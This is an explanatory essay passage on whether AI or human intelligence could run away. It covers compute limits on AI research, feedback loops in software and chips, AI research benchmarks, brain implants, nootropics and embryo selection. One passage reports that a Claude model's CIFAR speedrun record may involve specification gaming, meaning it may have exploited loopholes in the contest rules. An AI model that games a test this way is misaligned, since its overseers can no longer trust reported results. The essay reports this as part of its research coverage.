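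Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power, which is how readily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, and whether research accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computers eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are. Research could then accelerate only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would speed up, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

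The study covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year, 27 in all. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the study estimates how far the companies responded by using more of it per employee. The first model uses raw computing power and gives an elasticity of substitution between computing and thinking of 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace computing. The second model uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest AI models, which get more expensive as the models grow. This gives an elasticity of about zero, so extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

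Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second result. The assumption may also be far off, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The first result depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the elasticity dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

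An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. They concede that this would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, they propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Software, chip design and chip production

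If a shortage of computers limits AI research, AI might help make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and the extra chips run more AI.

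| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it can sustain acceleration alone | Possible increase before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | About 65% | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10⁵-fold on Earth |

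The last column is in units of effective computing power, which combines the number and speed of chips with the efficiency of the software. The probabilities are the report's rough judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together and at 90 percent for all three loops. They are confident about chip production because robots able to build every part of the supply chain, though none exist yet, could double their own number, and any improvement in the robots would make the next doubling faster.

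The report usefully corrects the idea that everything depends on software. If software progress stalled for lack of computers, the other two loops could restart it. But the loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. An explosion that had to wait for new factories would give governments and rival companies years to react. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

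The large numbers in the last column also translate into much smaller gains in ability. Recent jumps such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 each took about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power. A 10¹³-fold increase would therefore produce roughly four more jumps of that size, which could still make AI far more capable. This estimate already accounts for Thorstad's fifth objection, that ability grows much more slowly than resources.

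### Narrow and broad acceleration

The feedback cycle requires AI to get better at improving AI, which could happen without AI getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a narrow acceleration in the abilities that improve algorithms from a broad acceleration in the abilities that matter for the wider economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to mathematics, software and other subjects where a computer can easily check the answer.

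Premise 4 would then be true of AI research, while AI kept improving at its old pace in politics, business or medicine. The leading system would be extraordinarily good at AI research but might have little of the power described in the argument. Narrow progress could also become broad, for example if an AI working only to raise its test scores discovered how to learn a new job from a few examples.

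A narrow acceleration might not last, either. If AI can improve only the part of training that accounts for half the computation, then even cutting that part to nothing would only halve the total. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already runs at 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. AI agents that get better at their tasks also do not necessarily get better at producing further improvements, according to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026).

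### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI research requires deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, as well as programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

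Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing time. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The result is relevant to the dispute over computing power because better judgement made up for having less of it, at least in experiments small enough to run on one chip.

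The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every three months since. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, and the estimated chance that better experimental judgement alone would cause runaway growth rose from 51 to 88 percent. But the quality of the models' final results, measured without regard to computing time, still doubles only about every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a small advantage in score can correspond to many hours of computing.

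The tasks were also easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, two models became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. The human experts produced none either. People and AI both did well by combining and adapting known methods, so the test can't show which is better at inventing new ones.

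In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents research problems with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

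The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults. The study covers only two papers, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but the faults are specific enough to be convincing.

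In TasteVal, the same Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, close to the best human experts. The contrast suggests that AI can be nearly as good as an expert at improving a score and still be poor at deciding what is worth finding out, as one would expect from a narrow acceleration. Newer models may do better, since Opus 5.5 is well over twice as efficient as Opus 4.8 on Jaffe and Sherburn's measure.

If AI were greatly speeding up the discovery of better algorithms, public records might show it. In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* examined such records and found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of that gain is credited to AI. METR did find an obvious acceleration in software security. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption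 library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026, and AI had found at least 18 of the 39.

AI has begun to contribute to some of these records. In one contest, programmers compete to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, and an AI system holds the official record of about two seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a later attempt in which Claude Fable introduced new ideas, whereas earlier models had mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training. METR notes that the contest has not recognised Fable's time and that it is unclear whether the model exploited loopholes in the rules.

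METR's measures cover only published work, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep more efficient training methods secret. Algorithms could therefore be improving much faster inside the companies than in public. Cunningham and colleagues list the rate of improvement inside companies among the biggest unknowns in their calculation, and Tadepalli's result depends more on the rate of efficiency gains than on anything else.

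## Brain-computer interfaces as a route to higher intelligence

Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback cycle in 2007 with a brain-computer interface whose users design a better one. The example works only if the interface makes its users smarter, which existing devices mostly don't do. An interface could restore a lost ability, such as speech, or let a healthy person exchange information with a computer faster than a keyboard and screen allow. It could also improve thinking itself, for example by giving its user a better memory.

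Better thinking is the only benefit that clearly fits the argument. A device that lets a paralysed scientist work again may be very valuable, but it does not take her beyond the human range. Faster exchange of information with a computer is harder to classify, because its effect depends largely on whether the connection or the person's own thinking is the slow part. If a researcher spends a fifth of the day typing and clicking, making those steps instantaneous would raise her output by at most 25 percent, and her ideas would be no better. But if looking something up became as effortless as remembering it, an outside database might start to work like part of her memory.

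### Devices in late 2026

Implants for communication are still medical devices with few users. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of research up to early 2025, found 15 studies of electrodes placed inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. In every case, the person had a spinal cord injury, a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

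The most impressive record of everyday use comes from one man with ALS. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex for more than 3,800 hours at home, with no researcher present. As he tries to speak, software works out the likely speech sounds and then the words. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, rated 92 percent of them as at least mostly correct, and kept a full-time job.

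Another implant decodes attempted finger movements as keystrokes on an ordinary keyboard layout. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested it on two people in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*. One started at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reached 110, or 22 words per minute. The other's best speed was 47 characters per minute, according to Nature Asia. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy held steady as the faster typist sped up, so most of his improvement probably came from practice.

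Researchers score cursor control in bits per second, usually by multiplying the net number of correct selections per second by log₂(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of possible targets. On a grid of about a thousand squares, one correct click per second scores about 10. The man in Card's study scored 2.9. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced a record of 11.32 in October 2026. Able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an article on the fan site Tesla North. The best implant user can therefore point and click at least as well as ordinary mouse users.

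Healthy people have tried interfaces that need no surgery. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a Meta system used magnetic brain scans to reconstruct sentences that volunteers were typing from memory. It got 29 percent of the characters wrong, which is good for a scanner outside the skull but still makes it a worse way to enter text than the keyboards the volunteers were using.

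Neuralink has given implants to more than 30 people. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration let the company begin a late-stage trial, LINK, in November 2026. People with ALS may be eligible for the trial, though the implant remains experimental, according to Silverman. The company is also working on speech, robotic arms and vision. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk's larger aim is for humans and machines to become one.

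Synchron threads its electrodes through blood vessels to avoid major surgery, and Nautilus' *We've Got News for You About Supercharging Your Brain* (2022) describes it as dedicated to treating neurological disease. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is more openly interested in enhancement. It wants to link biological and artificial intelligence, and hopes to do so with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue.

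Some Chinese researchers have similar ambitions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked with King's College London to examine several hundred Chinese papers and patents, and concluded that China wants to enhance cognition in the general population and has realistic ways to do it. Papers and patents are better evidence of what researchers are attempting than of whether it will work. *A Paralyzed Man Just Typed 22 Words Per Minute With His Brain* (Blackwell, 2026) reports that China has also approved an invasive implant for commercial use.

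### Ten bits per second

Musk argues for a faster link between brains and computers on the grounds that people think much faster than they can type or talk. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said he expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people do not think faster than they can express their thoughts. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, equivalent to choosing one of 1,024 equally likely actions every second. An expert typist types 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists seem to rely on this predictability, because they slow down drastically when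 typing random letters.

The same conversion shows how implants compare with ordinary communication. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the figures for the fastest speech implant and for smartphones.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, faster of two users | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
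| Speech implant in daily use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fastest speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Reading aloud to an audience | 160 | 13 |

Slow fingers and tongues might account for these figures, so Zheng and Meister looked at contests in which people take in information first and act on it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a recent record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, almost all of which is lost by the time a person acts.

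If the estimate is right, Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the exact figure contested, and Zheng and Meister's own table includes 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. Much of the spread probably comes from how far each estimate allows for the predictability of language. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the implant maker Paradromics, puts the limit below 50. The difference hardly matters for Musk's forecast, since even a person who could use 50 bits per second would use only 1/20,000 of the capacity of a link of a million bits per second.

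A more serious doubt is whether these tests measure thought at all. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that every estimate comes from people using their natural bodies, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist, and nobody knows how fast it would be. But Jiang argues that reading such a stream might not help much, because the brain also prepares words that it then rejects. If an implant picked up all of them, the user would still need time to decide which ones to send.

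High-capacity implants could still be useful. Jiang points out that the brain's signals are noisy and spread over many neurons, so a device may need to record an enormous amount of data to recover a few reliable bits. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* also argues for devices with high data rates. The extra capacity would mainly make the devices more accurate and dependable.

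The estimate also doesn't measure intelligence. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits by choosing one, whether she is a grandmaster or a beginner. The grandmaster plays better because of the thinking behind her move, which a faster link would not give the beginner. So Zheng and Meister's estimate is a good reason not to expect much from faster exchange, but it doesn't show that an implant could never improve thinking.

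### Electrodes and memory

The best evidence that an implant might improve thinking comes from experiments on memory. Nautilus describes a set of experiments in which researchers at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, the University of Southern California and elsewhere stimulated the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. They tested people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The stimulation imitated patterns of brain activity from times when the same patient had remembered successfully, and short- and long-term memory improved by an average of 36 percent.

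Other researchers stimulate the brain only when it seems to be failing to form a memory. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, from 2018, software monitored patients' brain activity as they studied lists of words. When it detected signs that they would forget the current word, it stimulated the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain. Recall improved by about 15 percent. A later study of 47 patients, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects*, found that the benefit depended on the electrode being near the white matter that connects brain regions. Stimulation during sleep may help too. *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* reported better memory in 18 patients after a night with stimulation than after an undisturbed one.

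Stimulation can also make memory worse. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists at least six studies in which this happened, most of which stimulated the hippocampus or the tissue around it.

The effect of stimulation also depends on its timing. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* reports that stimulation improved recall when a patient's brain was encoding words poorly and reduced it when the brain was encoding them well. This suggests that stimulation brings a patient's bad moments closer to her good ones. Eliminating the bad moments would improve her memory overall, but these results don't indicate that she could do better than her current best.

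These experiments also can't show whether implants would help healthy people. Epilepsy often damages memory, so a patient may improve by a third and still remember less than the average person. Doctors choose electrode sites to suit the patient's treatment, not the research. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, a study of 50 adults with epilepsy, the clinical teams alone decided where the electrodes went. The tasks in these experiments involved remembering things like words, pictures and routes, which is very different from reasoning.

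No implant is known to have raised a healthy person's memory or reasoning above the normal range. This is only weak evidence that implants can't do so, because researchers have hardly been able to try. As Nautilus notes, researchers do not implant electrodes in people purely for experiments, and regulators are unlikely to approve implants for healthy users soon.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described a device that read signals from one part of a rat's hippocampus and passed them to another. It restored memory when the normal connection was blocked, and by sending an unusually clear signal it could also improve a rat's memory beyond its normal level. But the rat only had to remember which of two levers to press, and Bostrom wondered whether people would gain anything, since they can write things down.

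### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom thought healthy people were unlikely to use implants widely as enhancements any time soon. His first reason was surgical risk. Electrodes can cause infection or bleeding, and they can shift out of place. Even deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which can be very effective, has side effects. In one study he cited, patients with these implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Someone who can't move may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return.

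Nick Bostrom doubted that brain implants would benefit healthy people much, because they already have an excellent connection to computers. By his estimate, the retina sends almost 10 million bits per second to the brain, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from this data. Sending in more data would not help unless the rest of the brain could also interpret it faster. For output, an implant that read inner speech would do roughly what a microphone and speech recognition software already do.

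The remaining objection is that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, depending on its history, whereas computers can exchange files because they share standard formats. The pattern of neurons that stands for "justice" in one person would mean nothing in another person's brain, or to a computer. Language solves this problem by using words that both sides know. A device that bypassed words would have to translate between different representations in real time, and Bostrom suspected that anyone able to build such a translator could also build a human-level AI.

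Today's speech implants avoid this problem by reading attempts to move the mouth, so the user still has to put the thought into words. But Jiang notes that newer systems can partly reconstruct the meaning of language that a person hears or imagines. AI is also far more capable than it was in 2014, so the translator may no longer be the hardest part. Reading from and writing to a vast number of individual neurons remains far beyond any existing device.

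Writing knowledge into the brain would be the most valuable form of translation. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person taking in information at a card champion's speed, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A computer can copy that much in seconds. Jiang argues that physical skills, at least, can't be transferred this way. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, hearing and years of correcting errors, so her brain activity would not fit someone else's body. He leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written in directly.

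### Adding processing instead of bandwidth

Defenders of interfaces can reply that these objections apply mainly to devices that only speed up communication between the brain and a computer. A device that did some of the thinking inside the brain would not have to send everything through the user's eyes or fingers. It might, for instance, keep more items available at once than a person can hold in mind.

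Zheng and Meister's work gives this reply some support. They point out that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and that a player who could examine many lines at once would have a powerful advantage. They find it puzzling that people follow only one train of thought when the front part of the human brain has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. If the limit comes from how the brain is organised rather than from a shortage of neurons, a device might be able to relax it. But nobody has identified the cause, so nobody knows where such a device should connect or what it should do.

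Bostrom anticipated part of this reply. He argued that making full use of a flood of new information would mean upgrading almost the whole brain, and that a device able to do that would itself be an artificial general intelligence, which could just as well run outside the skull. This is persuasive for a device that does nearly all the thinking, but less so for a small addition, such as better working memory, which might be useless on its own and still make a person considerably more able.

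Vinge favoured intelligence amplification, but in 1993 he was already doubtful about high-bandwidth links. He thought direct connections were feasible at low rates, because the brain could learn to use them even if the electrodes were not placed exactly. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. Connecting to the optic nerve might provide a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine wiring of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a pathway to those the brain already has would be far harder, and putting a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

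He suggested having the grid in place while the brain was forming, so that the two could develop together. He proposed trying this on animal embryos and expected no success in the first years. Trying it on humans would raise ethical problems, and feedback would be extremely slow because each generation of users would have to grow up first.

Implants for adults would be quicker, but the hardware still takes years. Neuralink was founded in 2016, first put its device in a person in January 2024 and received permission for its late-stage trial almost three years later. Software improves much faster. Neuralink attributed its latest cursor record to decoders trained on 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and Card and colleagues upgraded their participant's decoder without operating again. If an implant ever improved thinking, some later improvements could therefore reach users as software updates.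 Developing them would require only computers and data, and AI systems could do much of the work.

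## Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic enhancement

Drugs and brain stimulation through the skull need no surgery, so researchers can test them on healthy volunteers, which is rarely possible with implants. The effects they have found are small. Genetic methods could in theory do much more, but almost all estimates of their effect on intelligence come from calculation, because any children whose parents selected them as embryos for intelligence are still very young.

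### Drugs and stimulation

The best-known candidates are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), modafinil and the amphetamines in Adderall. Doctors prescribe them for attention and sleep disorders, and some healthy students take them to study. Researchers often report a drug's effect as *d*, the gap between average scores on the drug and on a placebo, measured in standard deviations. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points.

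*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had a very large effect (*d* = 1.4). But according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, that meta-analysis found some effect on memory and no significant improvement in attention or executive function (planning and self-control). In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled controlled trials in healthy adults and found much smaller overall effects of 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, and no significant effect for dextroamphetamine. Even if these gains carried over fully to general intelligence, which is doubtful, they would amount to only 2 or 3 IQ points, and only until the drug wore off.

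*Enhancement stimulants* (2013) describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall that found no effect on any of its many measures, including memory and creativity. The trial was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

Electrical stimulation has a similarly small effect. In one common form, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak, steady current through the front of the brain. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* pooled studies in which healthy volunteers had a single session and then did working-memory tasks. The strength of the electric field in the brain explained at most 2.5 to 4 percent of the variation in performance, and the benefit was no greater than that of memory training. Lee, Lee and Kang (2023)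 combined 56 studies of stimulation with alternating current in *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* and also found a small improvement.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, gives a general reason to expect small effects in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. If a simple change to the brain made people much more intelligent without serious drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. He calls this Algernon's law, after a story about a mouse and a man whose enhanced intelligence fades. The law has exceptions where circumstances have changed. For example, a brain that used far more energy might have starved our ancestors, but the extra energy would hardly matter to someone with plenty of food. So a powerful drug may be possible, but the law suggests it would have to exploit a change of this kind.

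Benson-Tilsen dismisses smart drugs and brain training as "weaksauce". He is less sure about magnetic stimulation, which might remove inhibitions. But he doubts it would raise anyone's peak insight, since people sometimes reach that peak without it.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is a milder form of the human breeding that Good had in mind. A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, each with a different mixture of the parents' genes. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with intelligence in large studies. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

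The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

gain = *e*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

*R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves it because siblings vary genetically about half as much as people in general. The function *e*(*n*) is the average distance, in standard deviations, from the mean of a bell curve to the highest of *n* random draws. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

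Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Under the formula, a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ would produce that spread.

| Selection | Maximum gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
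| Best of 10, for five generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | Less than 130 |

Selecting from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, so using more embryos is not an easy way to get larger effects. Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection alone would have a significant but probably not drastic impact over the next 50 years.

Scores at the time were far less accurate than that. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested the idea with a real score. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples and simulated the embryos each pair might have. The score predicted 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing from five, a typical number for one round of IVF,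 gained about 2.5.

The scores have improved since then. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, put the best prediction among unrelated people at 11 percent. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a model that predicts about 19 percent, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Nucleus tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health database.

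With the Nucleus figure, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos is 15 × √(0.19/2), or about 4.6 points. The best of ten embryos should then be about 7 points (1.54 × 4.6) above the average one, and the best of five about 5.4 points above it. The 14.3 points that Nucleus reports for ten embryos is the gap between the best and the worst. The geneticist Sasha Gusev criticises such comparisons in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, because parents who didn't use the test would get a random embryo, not the worst one.

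Gusev thought that even a perfect score built from standard genetic studies would predict only 14 percent of the variation between siblings. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern put the limit for common genetic variants at 33 percent or more. Both estimates can be compared with actual scores on the same scale.

| Source of the figure | Variation predicted | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
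| Karavani and colleagues, actual score | 4.3% | 3 points |
| Gusev, upper limit | 14% | 6 points |
| Nucleus, actual score | 19% | 7.2 points |
| Gwern, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, assumption | 50% | 11.5 points |

Nucleus's genetic score already exceeds Gusev's limit. Differences in how researchers measure intelligence may explain this. Short tests contain a lot of random error, which hides part of the genetic effect. If 60 percent of the variation in test results reflects real differences in ability, a genetic score that predicts 14 percent of the variation in test results predicts about 23 percent of the variation in ability. Gusev's limit therefore looks too low, though a company's evaluation of its own product is weaker evidence than an independent evaluation would be.

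An average gain of 7 points is also a poor guide to any one child's IQ. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, parents of average IQ choose among ten embryos using a score that predicts 15 percent of the variation in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is about 106, but it could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below 100. The researchers also looked at height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families, and was shorter than the family's average in five.

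### Causes, correlations and side effects

A polygenic score for intelligence uses variants associated with high intelligence, but some of these associations may not be biological. If a variant happens to be common in families that can afford good schools, it may look like a cause of intelligence in a study of unrelated people. Comparing siblings removes most of this error because they grow up in the same family, but some results remain unexplained. Gusev cites an analysis of IQ in the UK Biobank in which the effects of variants that children inherited correlated at −0.59 with the apparent effects of the same variants in their parents. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a child's intelligence when inherited tend to lower it when only the parents have them. Gusev doubts that this is true and takes the result as a sign of how poorly researchers understand what the scores measure.

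Gene editing faces a further problem, because many variants in a score are only markers that lie close to the variant with the real effect, and changing the marker alone would achieve nothing. Markers are still useful for choosing between embryos, since an embryo usually inherits a marker together with the DNA around it. Scores also predict best in populations like those that supplied the data, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes, so they work less well for people without European ancestry.

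Selecting for one trait can change others. On average, genetic variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a higher risk of autism and with lower conscientiousness. Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment would multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4. The disorder is uncommon, so many parents might accept the added risk for a large enough benefit. But methods that produced much larger gains in intelligence would probably have larger side effects, including on traits that nobody has studied.

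### Editing and repeated selection

Benson-Tilsen wants far larger gains than embryo selection can give. He aims to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, roughly one person in a trillion would score that high, and only about 120 billion people have ever lived. Such a person would be beyond the human range, at least in whatever IQ tests measure.

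His survey compares many ways of enhancing human intelligence, in a table whose numbers he says are made up. One is to copy a human brain into a computer and improve the copy, which he considers dangerous because even partial success might amount to a major advance in AI. Surgeons might also transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons, but nobody knows how to grow good enough neurons or get them to connect usefully. He has more hope for gene editing in adults, and most for germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome already contains many favourable variants.

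Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a new generation. But the editing tools would have to reach a vast number of brain cells, they sometimes damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That could take someone already among the most able people alive past the human range, but no one has shown that editing an adult's brain cells can raise intelligence.

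Editing an embryo, or a stem cell that will become one, can start with a single cell. If each edit adds a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points takes 250 edits. If each edit also has a 1 percent chance of doing some harm, only about 8 percent of cells will be undamaged. A laboratory could edit many stem cells, check their DNA and use an undamaged one. Nobody can do that with the neurons in a living brain, which is another reason to expect more from editing early.

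Repeated selection would not require editing. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Shulman with describing the current form of the idea in 2009. Scientists would choose the embryos with the best scores, extract their stem cells and turn these into eggs and sperm. They would then combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos and repeat the process. Several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would gain less than 130 IQ points. With a score as accurate as Nucleus's, each round would gain about two-fifths less, lowering the limit to about 80.

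The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest part of germline engineering is getting the cell's epigenetic state right, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Errors in these marks can prevent healthy development. He thinks researchers already know well enough which genome to aim for. A genetic score that predicts 12 percent of the variation in IQ correlates with IQ at about a third. From this he infers that a genome scoring 10 standard deviations above average would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

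That inference goes far beyond the data. The UK Biobank has about half a million participants, so its highest score is probably less than five standard deviations above the average. Nobody knows whether the effects of variants keep adding up at twice that distance. The simple additive model gives absurd results at the extreme. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome each have two equally common versions, one slightly better for intelligence. People would have an average of 10,000 of the 20,000 possible good copies, with a standard deviation of about 71, so someone with all of them would score 141 standard deviations above average. Something else would surely limit intelligence long before that.

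Animal breeding is the best evidence that selection can push a trait well beyond its original range. Meat chickens today weigh more than four times as much as chickens of the 1950s did at the same age. Gusev replies that breeders control the animals' environment and can select from far larger populations. Fast-growing chickens also often have trouble walking, and while farmers may tolerate such a side effect in chickens, parents would not tolerate it in their children. The comparison still makes it hard to argue that human intelligence is at its biological limit, especially since natural selection never favored intelligence alone.

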